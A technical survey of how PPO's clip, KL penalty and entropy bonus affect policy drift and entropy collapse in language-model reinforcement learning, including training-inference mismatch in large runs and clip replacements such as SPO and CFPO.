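When a model trained with PPO stays near its starting point, the cause may be the clip, the KL penalty, a low learning rate or a short run. Gao and colleagues ran PPO without the KL penalty, and their results show that the clip doesn't limit the total distance. They think that PPO's implicit penalty on moving away from a recent policy makes the KL from the starting model grow much more slowly. That is plausible where the clip masks many tokens, but they didn't run PPO without the clip for comparison. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, the clip affected less than 5 per cent of the loss, so it could have slowed the movement only a little.

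The penalty's contribution depends heavily on β. Suppose the reward grows by 0.5 points per unit of d, in line with the square-root relation that Bai and colleagues found. The penalised reward is then 0.5d − βd², which is highest at d = 0.25/β:

| β | d where the two balance | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.02 | 12.5 | 156 |
| 0.001 | 250 | 62,500 |

The slope of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the straight line would stop being accurate long before the last row. Still, it helps explain what Bai and colleagues found. They used β = 0.001 and typically saw a KL below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, and they thought it might be "wholly unnecessary". Something else must have kept the KL below 100, most likely the size and number of the updates.

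Lowering the learning rate and shortening the run have much the same effect, since halving either one cuts the KL to about a quarter if the updates keep pointing in a similar direction. Halving the learning rate therefore only delays the drift, because training for twice as long cancels the benefit. Gao and colleagues used the same hyperparameters throughout, so their results don't measure how much the learning rate contributes to the drift.

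Early stopping puts a definite limit on how far the policy moves, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did as well as the KL penalty at the same KL. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward can keep rising after the true reward has peaked. A trainer needs a separate signal, such as fresh human comparisons or a second reward model trained on different data. The second model is cheaper, but Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may share errors.

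## Experiments on entropy and the clip range

The clip limits how far a policy moves and also affects how varied its responses are. In language models, it mostly removes gradients from unlikely tokens. The upper bound slows the increase in probability of good tokens, while the lower bound keeps bad ones from disappearing as quickly. In training with verifiable rewards, raising or removing the upper bound kept responses more varied. In one controlled comparison, this change helped the model solve more problems at least once in many attempts but barely changed its average accuracy.

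### Entropy and its collapse

A policy's entropy at one position is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens each have a probability of 25 per cent, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, it is 0.17. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which is 4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Training logs usually show the average entropy over all positions in the sampled responses.

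In entropy collapse, average entropy falls close to zero and the model writes nearly the same response every time. If the right first step for a problem has a probability of 3 per cent, sixteen responses have a 39 per cent chance of including it at least once. If that probability falls to 0.1 per cent, the chance drops to 1.6 per cent, and training can't reinforce a step that the model never samples. GRPO also gets no learning signal from a group of identical responses, since they all earn the same reward.

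Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, observed a sharp early drop across many runs. They trained eleven open-weight models from four families, using three algorithms and no reference penalty. Cui and colleagues found that after 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gain. The validation score R followed the entropy H closely:

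R = −a × e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula puts the highest possible score at b − a, when entropy reaches zero. If entropy starts at 0.6, a fall of 73 per cent brings 79 per cent of the available gain, close to the measured figure.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the models gain performance by losing entropy and stop improving when it runs out. The fit alone doesn't prove this, since score and entropy both change during training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that several methods' benchmark rankings didn't follow their entropy. A method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its models with 3 and 7 billion parameters still solved 61 and 71 per cent of MATH500 problems.

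### Which updates raise or lower entropy

Raising one token's logit by a small amount Δ changes the entropy by about

−p × (log p + H) × Δ,

where p is the token's probability. Entropy falls if p is above e^(−H) and rises if it is below. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, H is 0.80 and the dividing line is 0.45. Adding 0.1 to the logit of the most likely token lowers entropy by about 0.031, while adding 0.1 to that of the least likely one raises it by about 0.015.

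*CE-GPPO* (2025), which proposes a change to the clip, sorts updates into four types accordingly:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Cui and colleagues express the same pattern as a covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. Entropy falls when high-probability tokens also tend to have high advantages. The covariance stayed mostly positive in their runs because the models quickly encountered problems where their most likely answer was correct.

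### The entropy bonus

The entropy bonus adds α × H to the objective, where α is the weight written c₂ in PPO's original formula. Its gradient with respect to a token's logit is −α × p × (log p + H), where p is the token's probability. In the three-token example, this is −0.31α for the most likely token and about +0.16α and +0.15α for the other two. The bonus moves probability towards unlikely tokens whether they are good or bad.

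A weight that works well with a few actions can therefore fail with a large vocabulary. In a single decision, the policy that maximises average reward plus α × H gives each action a probability proportional to e^(reward/α). Suppose one action earns 1 and all the others earn 0. The table shows the total probability of the wrong actions under this ideal policy:

| Number of actions | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 |
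|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.014% | less than 0.000001% |
| 150,000 | 87% | 0.031% |

If every token carried a 0.031 per cent risk of being wrong, a response of 5,000 tokens would have only about a 21 per cent chance of containing no wrong token. *TRE* (2026) argues that, with vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, the entropy bonus adds negligible probability to each invalid token but a substantial amount across 100,000 of them, and that the risk compounds with length.

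Training may stop well before it reaches the ideal policy. The gradient of the entropy bonus is proportional to a token's probability, so it hardly changes a probability of one in a billion. The amount of probability that leaks to unlikely tokens also depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

Cui and colleagues found both the entropy bonus and the reference penalty ineffective against entropy collapse. *CE-GPPO* tested two weights for the bonus, α, in mathematics runs with GRPO. At α = 0.001, entropy fell more slowly but still ended at about 0.06, the same as without a bonus, and benchmark accuracy dropped. Tripling α to 0.003 made entropy explode and accuracy drop substantially.

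Later versions of the entropy bonus adjust its weight during training or leave out unlikely tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a bonus whose weight changes to keep entropy above a threshold. One threshold was 0.3657, the model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts before training began. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also describes an adaptive weight, but calculates entropy over a smaller set of tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. In the example above, keeping only 20 tokens would reduce the total probability of the wrong ones at α = 0.1 from 87 per cent to 0.09 per cent.

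### An early warning about rare actions

*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) describes how the clip affects exploration. Its main example is a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so it prefers the second-best action. At each iteration, the policy samples one action, and that action's probability moves to the edge of the clip range, with ε = 0.2. The other two probabilities each change by half as much in the opposite direction.

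| Sampled action | Chance | Best action's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Second-best | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0.22 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 0.176, so the best action becomes less likely on average. After six iterations, its expected probability is about 0.001. Its reward is twice that of the second-best action, but this doesn't help, because the clip stops both good actions at a ratio of 1.2 and the policy samples the second-best one three times as often.

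This simplified update always goes exactly to the edge of the range. Wang and colleagues also trained real PPO policies on the task, starting from random preferences. Three of the ten runs got stuck on a worse action. The plain policy gradient found the best action, so Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed clip range.

The TRGPPO method sets the range for each action from a limit on KL divergence. It calculates the highest and lowest ratios that any policy within the limit could give that action, and never makes the range narrower than PPO's. With a limit of 0.02 nats, an action with a probability of 50 per cent may reach a ratio of about 1.2, and one with a probability of 1 per cent may reach about 4.4.

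TRGPPO earned more reward than PPO on five of six simulated control tasks, with ten seeds per task. On Walker2d it averaged 3,887 against PPO's 3,276. Its entropy stayed clearly higher, while its KL divergence from the sampling policy was similar. Widening the range to ε = 0.6 for every action failed on most tasks. The policy could therefore explore more without larger updates overall, as long as the range was widened for rare actions rather than for all of them.

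### A higher upper bound in DAPO

*DAPO* made a simpler change for language models, called Clip-Higher, which keeps the lower bound at 0.8 but raises the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28. A token that starts at 1 per cent probability and rises to the upper bound in every iteration then reaches 50 per cent after 16 iterations instead of 22. *DAPO* kept the lower bound unchanged because widening it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

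The developers trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. Each iteration used 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and took 16 gradient steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the ordinary clip range, entropy fell quickly and some groups of responses became almost identical. The tokens that the upper bound masked had an average probability below 0.2, which is consistent with the bound mainly restraining unlikely tokens. With the higher upper bound, entropy stayed higher and the responses were more varied.

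The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. *DAPO* added its techniques one after another and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + replacing prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

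Clip-Higher added two points, which is less than one problem out of 30. The order in which techniques are added also matters, since one may help more once others are in place. VAPO reports that removing the same change from its finished recipe lowered the score by 14 points.

Cui and colleagues compared Clip-Higher with two methods of their own that act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov removes the gradients of some of these tokens, and KL-Cov puts a KL penalty on them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for a training library, gives the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

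| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These averages differ by up to 1.3 points from simple averages of the seven scores, so small gaps between them mean little. The gains from Clip-Higher were also uneven. On the larger model, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 21.8 to 35.6 but lowered the MATH-500 score from 84.2 to 77.2.

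Clip-Cov has had mixed results elsewhere. After earlier attempts to control entropy had failed, Verma used Clip-Cov on only 0.02 per cent of tokens while training an agent, and entropy declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, however, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent on MATH500 within 400 steps. Its responses ran to the length limit and almost all failed, which left few differences in reward to learn from.

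### Opposite effects of the two bounds

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the clip's effect on entropy from the reward's. They first analyzed random rewards, which favor no token over another. Without clipping, such rewards leave entropy unchanged on average, at least for small steps, so any systematic change must come from the clip.

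In most contexts a language model has one dominant token, whose probability can't rise by 20 per cent because it is already close to 1. The tokens that leave the clip range are therefore mostly unlikely ones. The upper bound lowers entropy because it removes updates that would make these tokens even more likely. The lower bound has the opposite effect, since it removes updates that would make them even less likely.

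Park and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with separate parameters for every context, if one token is dominant enough. They checked that condition on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The top token had at least 90 per cent of the probability at 78 per cent of positions before training, and at 92 per cent after 360 steps. When they started from random weights, where no token dominates, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

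In Qwen, Llama and Olmo models trained with random rewards and the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, the upper bound had the stronger effect and entropy fell. A policy's outputs can therefore become less varied even when the rewards contain no information.

Another experiment tested the clip in a real network with real rewards. After one ordinary update, a 3-billion-parameter model and its optimiser state were copied, and the second update was run in four ways: with no clip, with only the lower bound, with only the upper bound, and with both. Adding the lower bound raised entropy by about 0.0005 to 0.0006, and adding the upper bound lowered it by about 0.0015 to 0.0016. These changes are small, but they come from one gradient step, and a run has hundreds or thousands.

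In full training runs on mathematics, they removed one bound at a time from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, in per cent, with standard deviations across three runs:

| Clip range | Average accuracy over 32 attempts | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No lower bound | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
| No upper bound | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

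Without the upper bound, the model solved more problems at least once, but its average accuracy hardly changed. The drop without the lower bound was within the variation between runs. Fifteen combinations of bounds on a smaller model showed the same pattern. Higher entropy was associated with more problems solved at least once, but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

Real rewards themselves lower entropy by suppressing wrong lines of reasoning. Removing the clip's upper bound made entropy rise with random rewards, but entropy still fell with real rewards, though more slowly. The clip therefore contributes to entropy collapse but is not its only cause.

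### Keeping the gradients of clipped tokens

*CE-GPPO* restores part of the gradient that the clip removes. Where PPO's gradient factor would be zero, CE-GPPO uses β₂ × (1 + ε) × A if the ratio is above the clip range and β₁ × (1 − ε) × A if it is below. With ε = 0.2, β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 1, a token with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.5 has a factor of 1.2, and one with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 0.5 has a factor of −0.4. Setting β₁ and β₂ to zero gives ordinary PPO clipping.

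The weights work as controls for entropy. A large β₁ pushes unlikely bad tokens down further, so entropy falls faster. A large β₂ raises unlikely good tokens and slows the fall. The experiments used two reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled into Qwen networks, with up to 1,000 steps of training on about 30,000 mathematics problems. The table averages the reported scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

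| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2 | 60.8 |
| GRPO | 49.1 | 60.5 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 52.4 | 64.5 |
| *CE-GPPO*, β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 1 | 54.9 | 65.3 |
| *CE-GPPO*, β₁ = 0.75, β₂ = 1 | 54.1 | 67.5 |

Higher entropy didn't always improve accuracy. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1, the larger model's entropy rose early in training without a clear gain in accuracy. With Clip-Higher, entropy also rose, but later, from about step 300, while *CE-GPPO* with well-chosen weights had slowly declining entropy and higher accuracy.

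With these gradients restored, the gradient norm and the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current one stayed stable. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the policy seems to have stayed close to the sampling policy without needing a gradient of exactly zero outside the clip range. How a method treats the restored gradients may still matter, since CISPO, which also keeps them, collapsed in the same comparison.

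### Preference RLHF

These language model results all come from verifiable or random rewards, but the mechanism doesn't depend on how a response earns its reward. It requires a dominant token in most contexts and enough policy movement for probability ratios to leave the clip range. Preference RLHF often meets the first condition at least partly, as the concentrated probabilities in Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama model suggest.

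The second condition is less certain. DAPO takes 16 steps per iteration at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which allows eight times as much movement as the two steps Ahmadian and colleagues take at the same rate. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clip made little difference, as did Zheng and colleagues. The policies that collapsed in Zheng and colleagues' runs became more concentrated, but the clip probably wasn't the main reason. The sensitivity of their entropy bonus does match the results from mathematics.

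A higher upper bound may also help less when training on human preferences. Solving a problem once in 32 attempts is useful when a program can pick out the correct answer, but a person using a chatbot usually sees only one response.

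## Reports from large runs with stale or mismatched samples

In large training runs, a token's probability ratio can be outside the clip range before the trainer has taken any steps on it. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model give slightly different probabilities even when their weights are identical, and the responses often come from an older version of the model. The choice of probability for the ratio's denominator therefore determines what the clip limits. Several runs collapsed despite a clip. Higher numerical precision, reweighted samples and fresher samples have all stabilised such runs, but researchers disagree about some of these remedies.

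### Why large runs are different

Few ratios left the clip range in Ahmadian and colleagues' preference RLHF runs, because the runs took only two small steps on each batch. Saving time matters more in large reasoning runs, where long responses are slow to generate. Yao, Liu and colleagues' *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026) puts generation at about 70 per cent of the training time in a 32-billion-parameter run with DAPO's recipe, so halving the generation time would shorten such a run by about 35 per cent.

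Developers generate responses with programs built for speed, such as vLLM and SGLang, and compute gradients with others, such as FSDP and Megatron. They also take multiple gradient steps on each batch, for example 16 in DAPO. Asynchronous systems keep generating while the trainer updates the weights, to avoid idle hardware. By the time a long response reaches the trainer, the weights that produced it may be several updates old.

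### How identical weights give different probabilities

The mismatch begins with rounding. Most language model training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003 in that order, rounding to BF16 after each addition. Both times, 1.003 rounds back to 1, so the result is 1. If the program adds the two small numbers first, they make about 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078.

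The generating and training programs add numbers in different orders. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to generation producing tokens one at a time, while training processes a whole response in parallel. The programs also split the model differently across processors. Yao and colleagues found that the largest gap between the two programs' probabilities grew with the difference in how they split the model and with response length.

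BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the software stores logits in this format, an error of one rounding step in a logit of 20 multiplies the token's odds by e^0.125, or 1.13. A token with a probability of 0.0001 then has a ratio of 1.13, although its probability has risen by only 0.000013. The same error would raise a probability of 0.90 to 0.911, an increase of about 0.011 but a ratio of only 1.01.

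In 2026, Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the two programs running identical weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 30-billion-parameter model. The ratio was highly volatile for unlikely tokens, while total variation was more stable. A clip on this ratio can therefore mask a rare token with positive advantage at the first step, before the policy has changed.

Some gaps are much larger than one rounding step would produce. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in a blog post that vLLM gave certain tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave them 0. In their later talk, the largest gap was 1.0 in the 32-billion-parameter run, but about 0.4 in a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics. These are the largest gaps across many tokens, so they don't describe a typical token. The group changed vLLM to return the exact probabilities it had sampled from and to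 compute its last layer in 32-bit precision, which helped but didn't remove the gap entirely.

### Different experts for the same token

In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding error can cause a large change in a token's probability. The layers of these models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If the last expert to qualify scores 0.1001 and the next one scores 0.1000, an error of 0.0002 can swap them, and the token then passes through a different expert.

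Routing replay prevents the swap by storing the choice of experts and reusing it. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a version in which the trainer reuses the experts that the generating program chose. It argues that earlier remedies, including reweighted samples, don't fully solve the problem in these models. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a different version, in which the current policy uses the experts that the old policy activated. If the trainer itself records those experts, the choice stays constant across gradient steps but may not match the generating program's choice.

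Replay has its own drawback, because training also changes the router. *PR2* (2026) points out that the stored choices become stale. The trainer then computes gradients through experts that the current model might no longer choose.

### What the denominator changes

A sampled token can have three different probabilities. The generating program records one when it writes the token. The trainer can recompute the probability with the same weights and its own software. The third is the token's probability under the current policy. They are related by

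current / generated = (recomputed / generated) × (current / recomputed).

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first factor on the right the mismatch ratio and the second the update ratio. Standard clipping applies to the update ratio. Some software puts the generating program's probability in the denominator instead, which can reverse the clip's effect on a token:

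| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Generating program's probability | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Recomputed probability | 0.0120 | 0.0080 |
| Current probability | 0.0138 | 0.0098 |
| Current ÷ recomputed | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Current ÷ generated | 1.38 | 0.98 |

If both tokens have a positive advantage and ε is 0.2, clipping against the recomputed probability masks only token B, while clipping against the generating program's probability masks only token A.

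Stale samples add another choice, because the trainer can recompute the probability with the old weights that produced the sample or with its latest weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, sort correction methods by their denominator:

| Probability in the denominator | What moves the ratio away from 1 |
|---|---|
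| The generating program's | Numerical mismatch, staleness and steps on the current batch |
| The trainer's, with the weights that produced the sample | Staleness and steps on the current batch |
| The trainer's, with its weights just before the current batch | Steps on the current batch only |

With the last of these denominators, every ratio starts at 1 however old the samples are. The clip still limits movement within the batch, but it has no effect on the distance from the policy that generated the responses.

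### Separating the two roles of the old policy

*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) explains that PPO's old policy has two roles. It is used to correct for the samples having come from a different policy, and it is the point from which the clip measures movement. The correction requires the policy that generated the samples, but the paper argues that the clip can use any recent policy, because its purpose is to control how fast the policy changes.

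Their decoupled objective uses a different policy for each role:

(p_recent / q) × min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ), with r = p / p_recent.

q is the token's probability under the policy that generated it, p_recent is its probability under a recent policy, and p is its current probability. Suppose q = 0.02, p_recent = 0.05, p = 0.055, and the advantage is positive. The ordinary ratio is p/q = 2.75, so a clip against the generating policy would mask the token. In the decoupled objective, r = p/p_recent = 1.1, so the token keeps its gradient, with an extra weight of p_recent/q = 2.5. If ε is infinite, p_recent cancels out and only the ordinary ratio remains.

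*Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) describes two modes that the training library verl offers. Decoupled mode recomputes the probabilities before training on a batch and clips against the recomputed values. Bypass mode clips against the probabilities from the program that generated the samples, which saves a forward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, this saves about a quarter of the trainer's computation.

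As Li and colleagues describe, asynchronous systems such as AReaL limit how stale samples may become and weight each token by the ratio of its probability under a newer policy to the probability recorded when it was sampled. This corrects the gradient only if the weighted estimate isn't too noisy, and a few very large weights can make it too noisy.

### Truncated importance sampling

Truncated importance sampling limits the weight of each token to

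min( recomputed / generated, C ).

At C = 2, a token whose probability was 0.01 at generation and 0.05 when recomputed gets a weight of 2 instead of 5. The cap reduces noise but introduces some bias, because the weight no longer fully corrects for the mismatch. Unlike PPO's clip, the cap doesn't set the token's gradient to zero.

Yao and colleagues compared methods on school mathematics, using PPO and a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and only this one worked consistently. Recomputing the probabilities without any extra weight could lead to entropy collapse. Uncapped weights amplified gradient noise and made training unstable. Clipping directly against the generating program's probabilities could mask tokens before the first update.

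The correction also improved the 32-billion-parameter run on harder mathematics. Generating samples with 8-bit numbers increases the mismatch, but with the correction, the run with 8-bit generation did as well as a corrected run with 16-bit generation and better than an uncorrected run with 16-bit generation. In a 1.5-billion-parameter run where the mismatch was small, the correction didn't always help, though it did no harm.

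Qi and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems. The model could already solve each problem some of the time, so a stable method should eventually reach 100 per cent training accuracy. Methods with truncated weights collapsed early and did much worse than the same methods without truncation. Qi and colleagues suspect that truncation mostly affects rare tokens, whose ratios vary the most, and so systematically weakens their gradients. The two groups used different models, tasks and objectives, so their results don't show when truncation becomes harmful.

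Another approach uses one ratio for the whole response. This gives an unbiased correction if the software doesn't truncate the ratio, but the ratio grows quickly with length. Li calculates that if each token has a ratio of 1.1, the whole-response ratio is about 2.6 for ten tokens and 13,780 for a hundred. Masking every response whose ratio exceeds a fixed limit would therefore remove mostly long responses. *P1-VL* (2026), a report on a model for physics problems, describes a mask that instead uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.1 in both of Li's examples.

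### Collapses and their causes

A reported collapse shows that a training recipe can fail at that scale, but not why, because developers often change the model, software, data and several stabilising techniques together. Experiments that change one part of a recipe are more informative, though they usually use smaller models.

Qi and colleagues (2025) switched the number format from BF16 to FP16. Both use 16 bits, but FP16 gives more of them to precision and fewer to range. Its steps near 1 are eight times smaller, but small gradients can round to zero. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing gradients and dividing the gradients by the same number afterwards. The switch nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable with several algorithms, including GRPO and the plain policy gradient. The experiments covered a 14-billion-parameter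 model, mixture-of-experts models and two training libraries.

Without further training, neither format consistently gave better answers, so answer quality doesn't explain the improvement with FP16. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 30.9 per cent on AIME 2024 in FP16 and 29.9 per cent in BF16. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it scored 20.1 per cent in FP16 and 22.6 per cent in BF16. But FP16, the more precise format, also makes the trainer's own calculations more accurate, so the smaller mismatch may not account for the whole gain in stability.

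FP16 also addresses the risk that the best model weights for the training software aren't the best for the generating software. Reweighting can't address this because its gradients improve the policy as the training software computes it, while users receive answers from the generating software.

In 2026, Qi and colleagues tested which probabilities should be the denominator of the clipped ratio. A PPO variant that used recomputed probabilities failed to control the mismatch and collapsed. They then took a stable method that measured policy change from the generating program's probabilities and changed it only to measure from recomputed probabilities instead. The mismatch grew, and this method's performance collapsed too. They conclude that the limit must be measured from the policy that generated the samples.

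This is stronger evidence about the cause than a collapse in a run with many changes. It also suggests that a clipped run can fail when an update enlarges the gap between the two programs, because recomputing the probabilities resets the clipped ratio to 1 at the next batch and the gap can keep growing. Hilton and colleagues' argument for a recent reference point concerned old samples, not numerical errors that training can enlarge.

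The Qwen team's *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) is more favorable to the standard remedies. It found that importance-sampling correction, clipping and routing replay all stabilised training, and it attributes this to their keeping the surrogate objective a reliable guide to the reward of the whole response. Once training was stable, long runs from the same base model reached similar performance regardless of how far the samples were from the current policy. The remedies may therefore mainly prevent runs from collapsing and have less effect on the final model's quality.

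The PPO variant that collapsed in Qi and colleagues' test follows the Qwen study's design, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The evidence is also mixed on whether a run needs routing replay. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Qi and colleagues' CISPO baseline collapsed without replay. But their own method, DPPO, did better without replay than the baselines did with it, and adding replay improved DPPO further.

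### How old samples can be

Hilton and colleagues tested staleness on 16 video games by storing samples for a fixed number of iterations before training on them. With the decoupled objective, performance fell little until the samples were about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 game steps. Ordinary PPO did worse even with slightly stale samples. Training became highly unstable when they treated a recent policy as the one that had generated the samples. When they used the true generating policy for both the correction and the clip, learning was unnecessarily slow, though the tighter limit helped with very old samples.

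These results don't show how old language model samples can safely be, because eight iterations can move a policy very little or a great deal. Li and colleagues found that, in their runs, the effect of staleness depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the learning rate would therefore allow samples to be about twice as many steps old. They cite a study of asynchronous GRPO that found a similar limit.

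Their experiments separated staleness from numerical mismatch. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on the Countdown arithmetic game for 40 steps, three times per method. In one condition, the generating program used 8-bit numbers but always had the latest weights. In the other, it used 16-bit numbers but kept the initial weights throughout. The table gives the final test accuracy in per cent. The model started at 8.2 and reached 46.5 with fresh 16-bit samples:

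| Method | 8-bit generation | Stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| PPO without the clip | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |

PPO took four steps per batch, and the clip made a large difference with 8-bit generation. It didn't help with stale generation because the ratio's denominator came from the trainer just before each batch, so the ratio left out the updates made between generating the samples and training on them. Li and colleagues' method, which clips against the weights that generated the samples, reached 31.7 per cent with stale samples. That method also makes other corrections, so the gain doesn't come from the denominator alone.

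The numerical mismatch stayed near 0.02 nats per token in these runs, while the difference due to stale weights grew a hundredfold. The steady mismatch seems to conflict with the growth that Qi and colleagues observed, but 40 steps may be too few to see it grow.

Importance weights eventually failed as well. The effective sample size, 1 divided by the average squared ratio, measures how much of a batch contributes useful information. If 99 per cent of tokens have a ratio of 0.9 and the remaining 1 per cent have 10.9, the average ratio is 1, but the effective sample size is about half the batch. On Qwen3-1.7B with stale samples, the effective sample size fell below half the batch at step 11, and from then on the policy moved far from the one that fresh samples produced. Accuracy fell from 33.4 per cent before training to 0.5 per cent at the end.

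Li and colleagues' method copies the latest weights to the generating program whenever the effective sample size falls below half. Each 1.7-billion-parameter run copied the weights only once in 40 steps, and average accuracy reached 51.9 per cent, compared with 57.6 per cent with fresh samples.

Without these copies, two of the three runs ended below their starting accuracy, even though the clip used the generating weights as its reference. Their KL divergence from a policy trained on fresh samples, measured on text from the stale model, did not reveal the problem. The change appeared in the trained models' own responses, where about 90 per cent of the KL divergence from the initial model came from tokens to which that model had given a probability below 0.001. A trainer that measures distance only on stale samples could miss such a collapse, so it also needs to check fresh responses from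 the current policy.

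## Experiments that replace the token-ratio test

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the clip's failures: the clip doesn't pull a ratio back once the ratio has left the range, a ratio is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, a single token is the wrong unit, and masking discards useful gradients. Each explanation has led to a replacement for the clip. The best-supported replacement measures how much probability has moved, and two groups tested it separately. However, most of the comparisons used only one standard setting for the clipped baseline, and few involved training on human preferences.

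### Pulling ratios back

Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), which Xie and colleagues developed in simulated environments, replaces a token's clipped term with

r·A − |A| × (r − 1)² / (2ε).

For a positive advantage this is highest at a ratio of 1 + ε, and for a negative one at 1 − ε. These are the clip's own bounds, but beyond them the value falls instead of staying flat. The table compares the gradient factors at ε = 0.2:

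| Advantage | Ratio | Clip | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 0 | −2.25 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −5.25 |

SPO also weakens the gradient inside the clip range, which Wang and colleagues' rollback doesn't do. If SPO trains more stably, the cause could therefore be slower updates rather than the pull that brings ratios outside the range back toward it. SPO also enlarges the gradient on the side of the range that PPO leaves unclipped. For a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 50, the gradient factor is −12,300 under SPO and −50 under PPO.

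Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, applied the formula to language models under the name CFPO. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with ε = 0.2 and the same learning rate for CFPO and GRPO. Each epoch was one gradient step on the whole batch. The table gives accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, in per cent, for models without earlier instruction tuning:

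| Epochs per batch | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, CFPO | 3B, GRPO | 3B, CFPO | 7B, GRPO | 7B, CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| 4 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 64.8 | 61.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 53.0 | 46.2 | 59.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| 16 | 7.4 | 38.0 | 22.0 | 60.4 | 0.2 | 20.6 |

CFPO tolerated more reuse of each batch but didn't raise the best score by much, if at all. It did worse on school mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter model solved 66 per cent of the problems with CFPO and 76 per cent with GRPO after four epochs per batch. Çağatan and colleagues attribute this to weaker instruction following, since the CFPO models more often left answers unfinished or used the wrong language.

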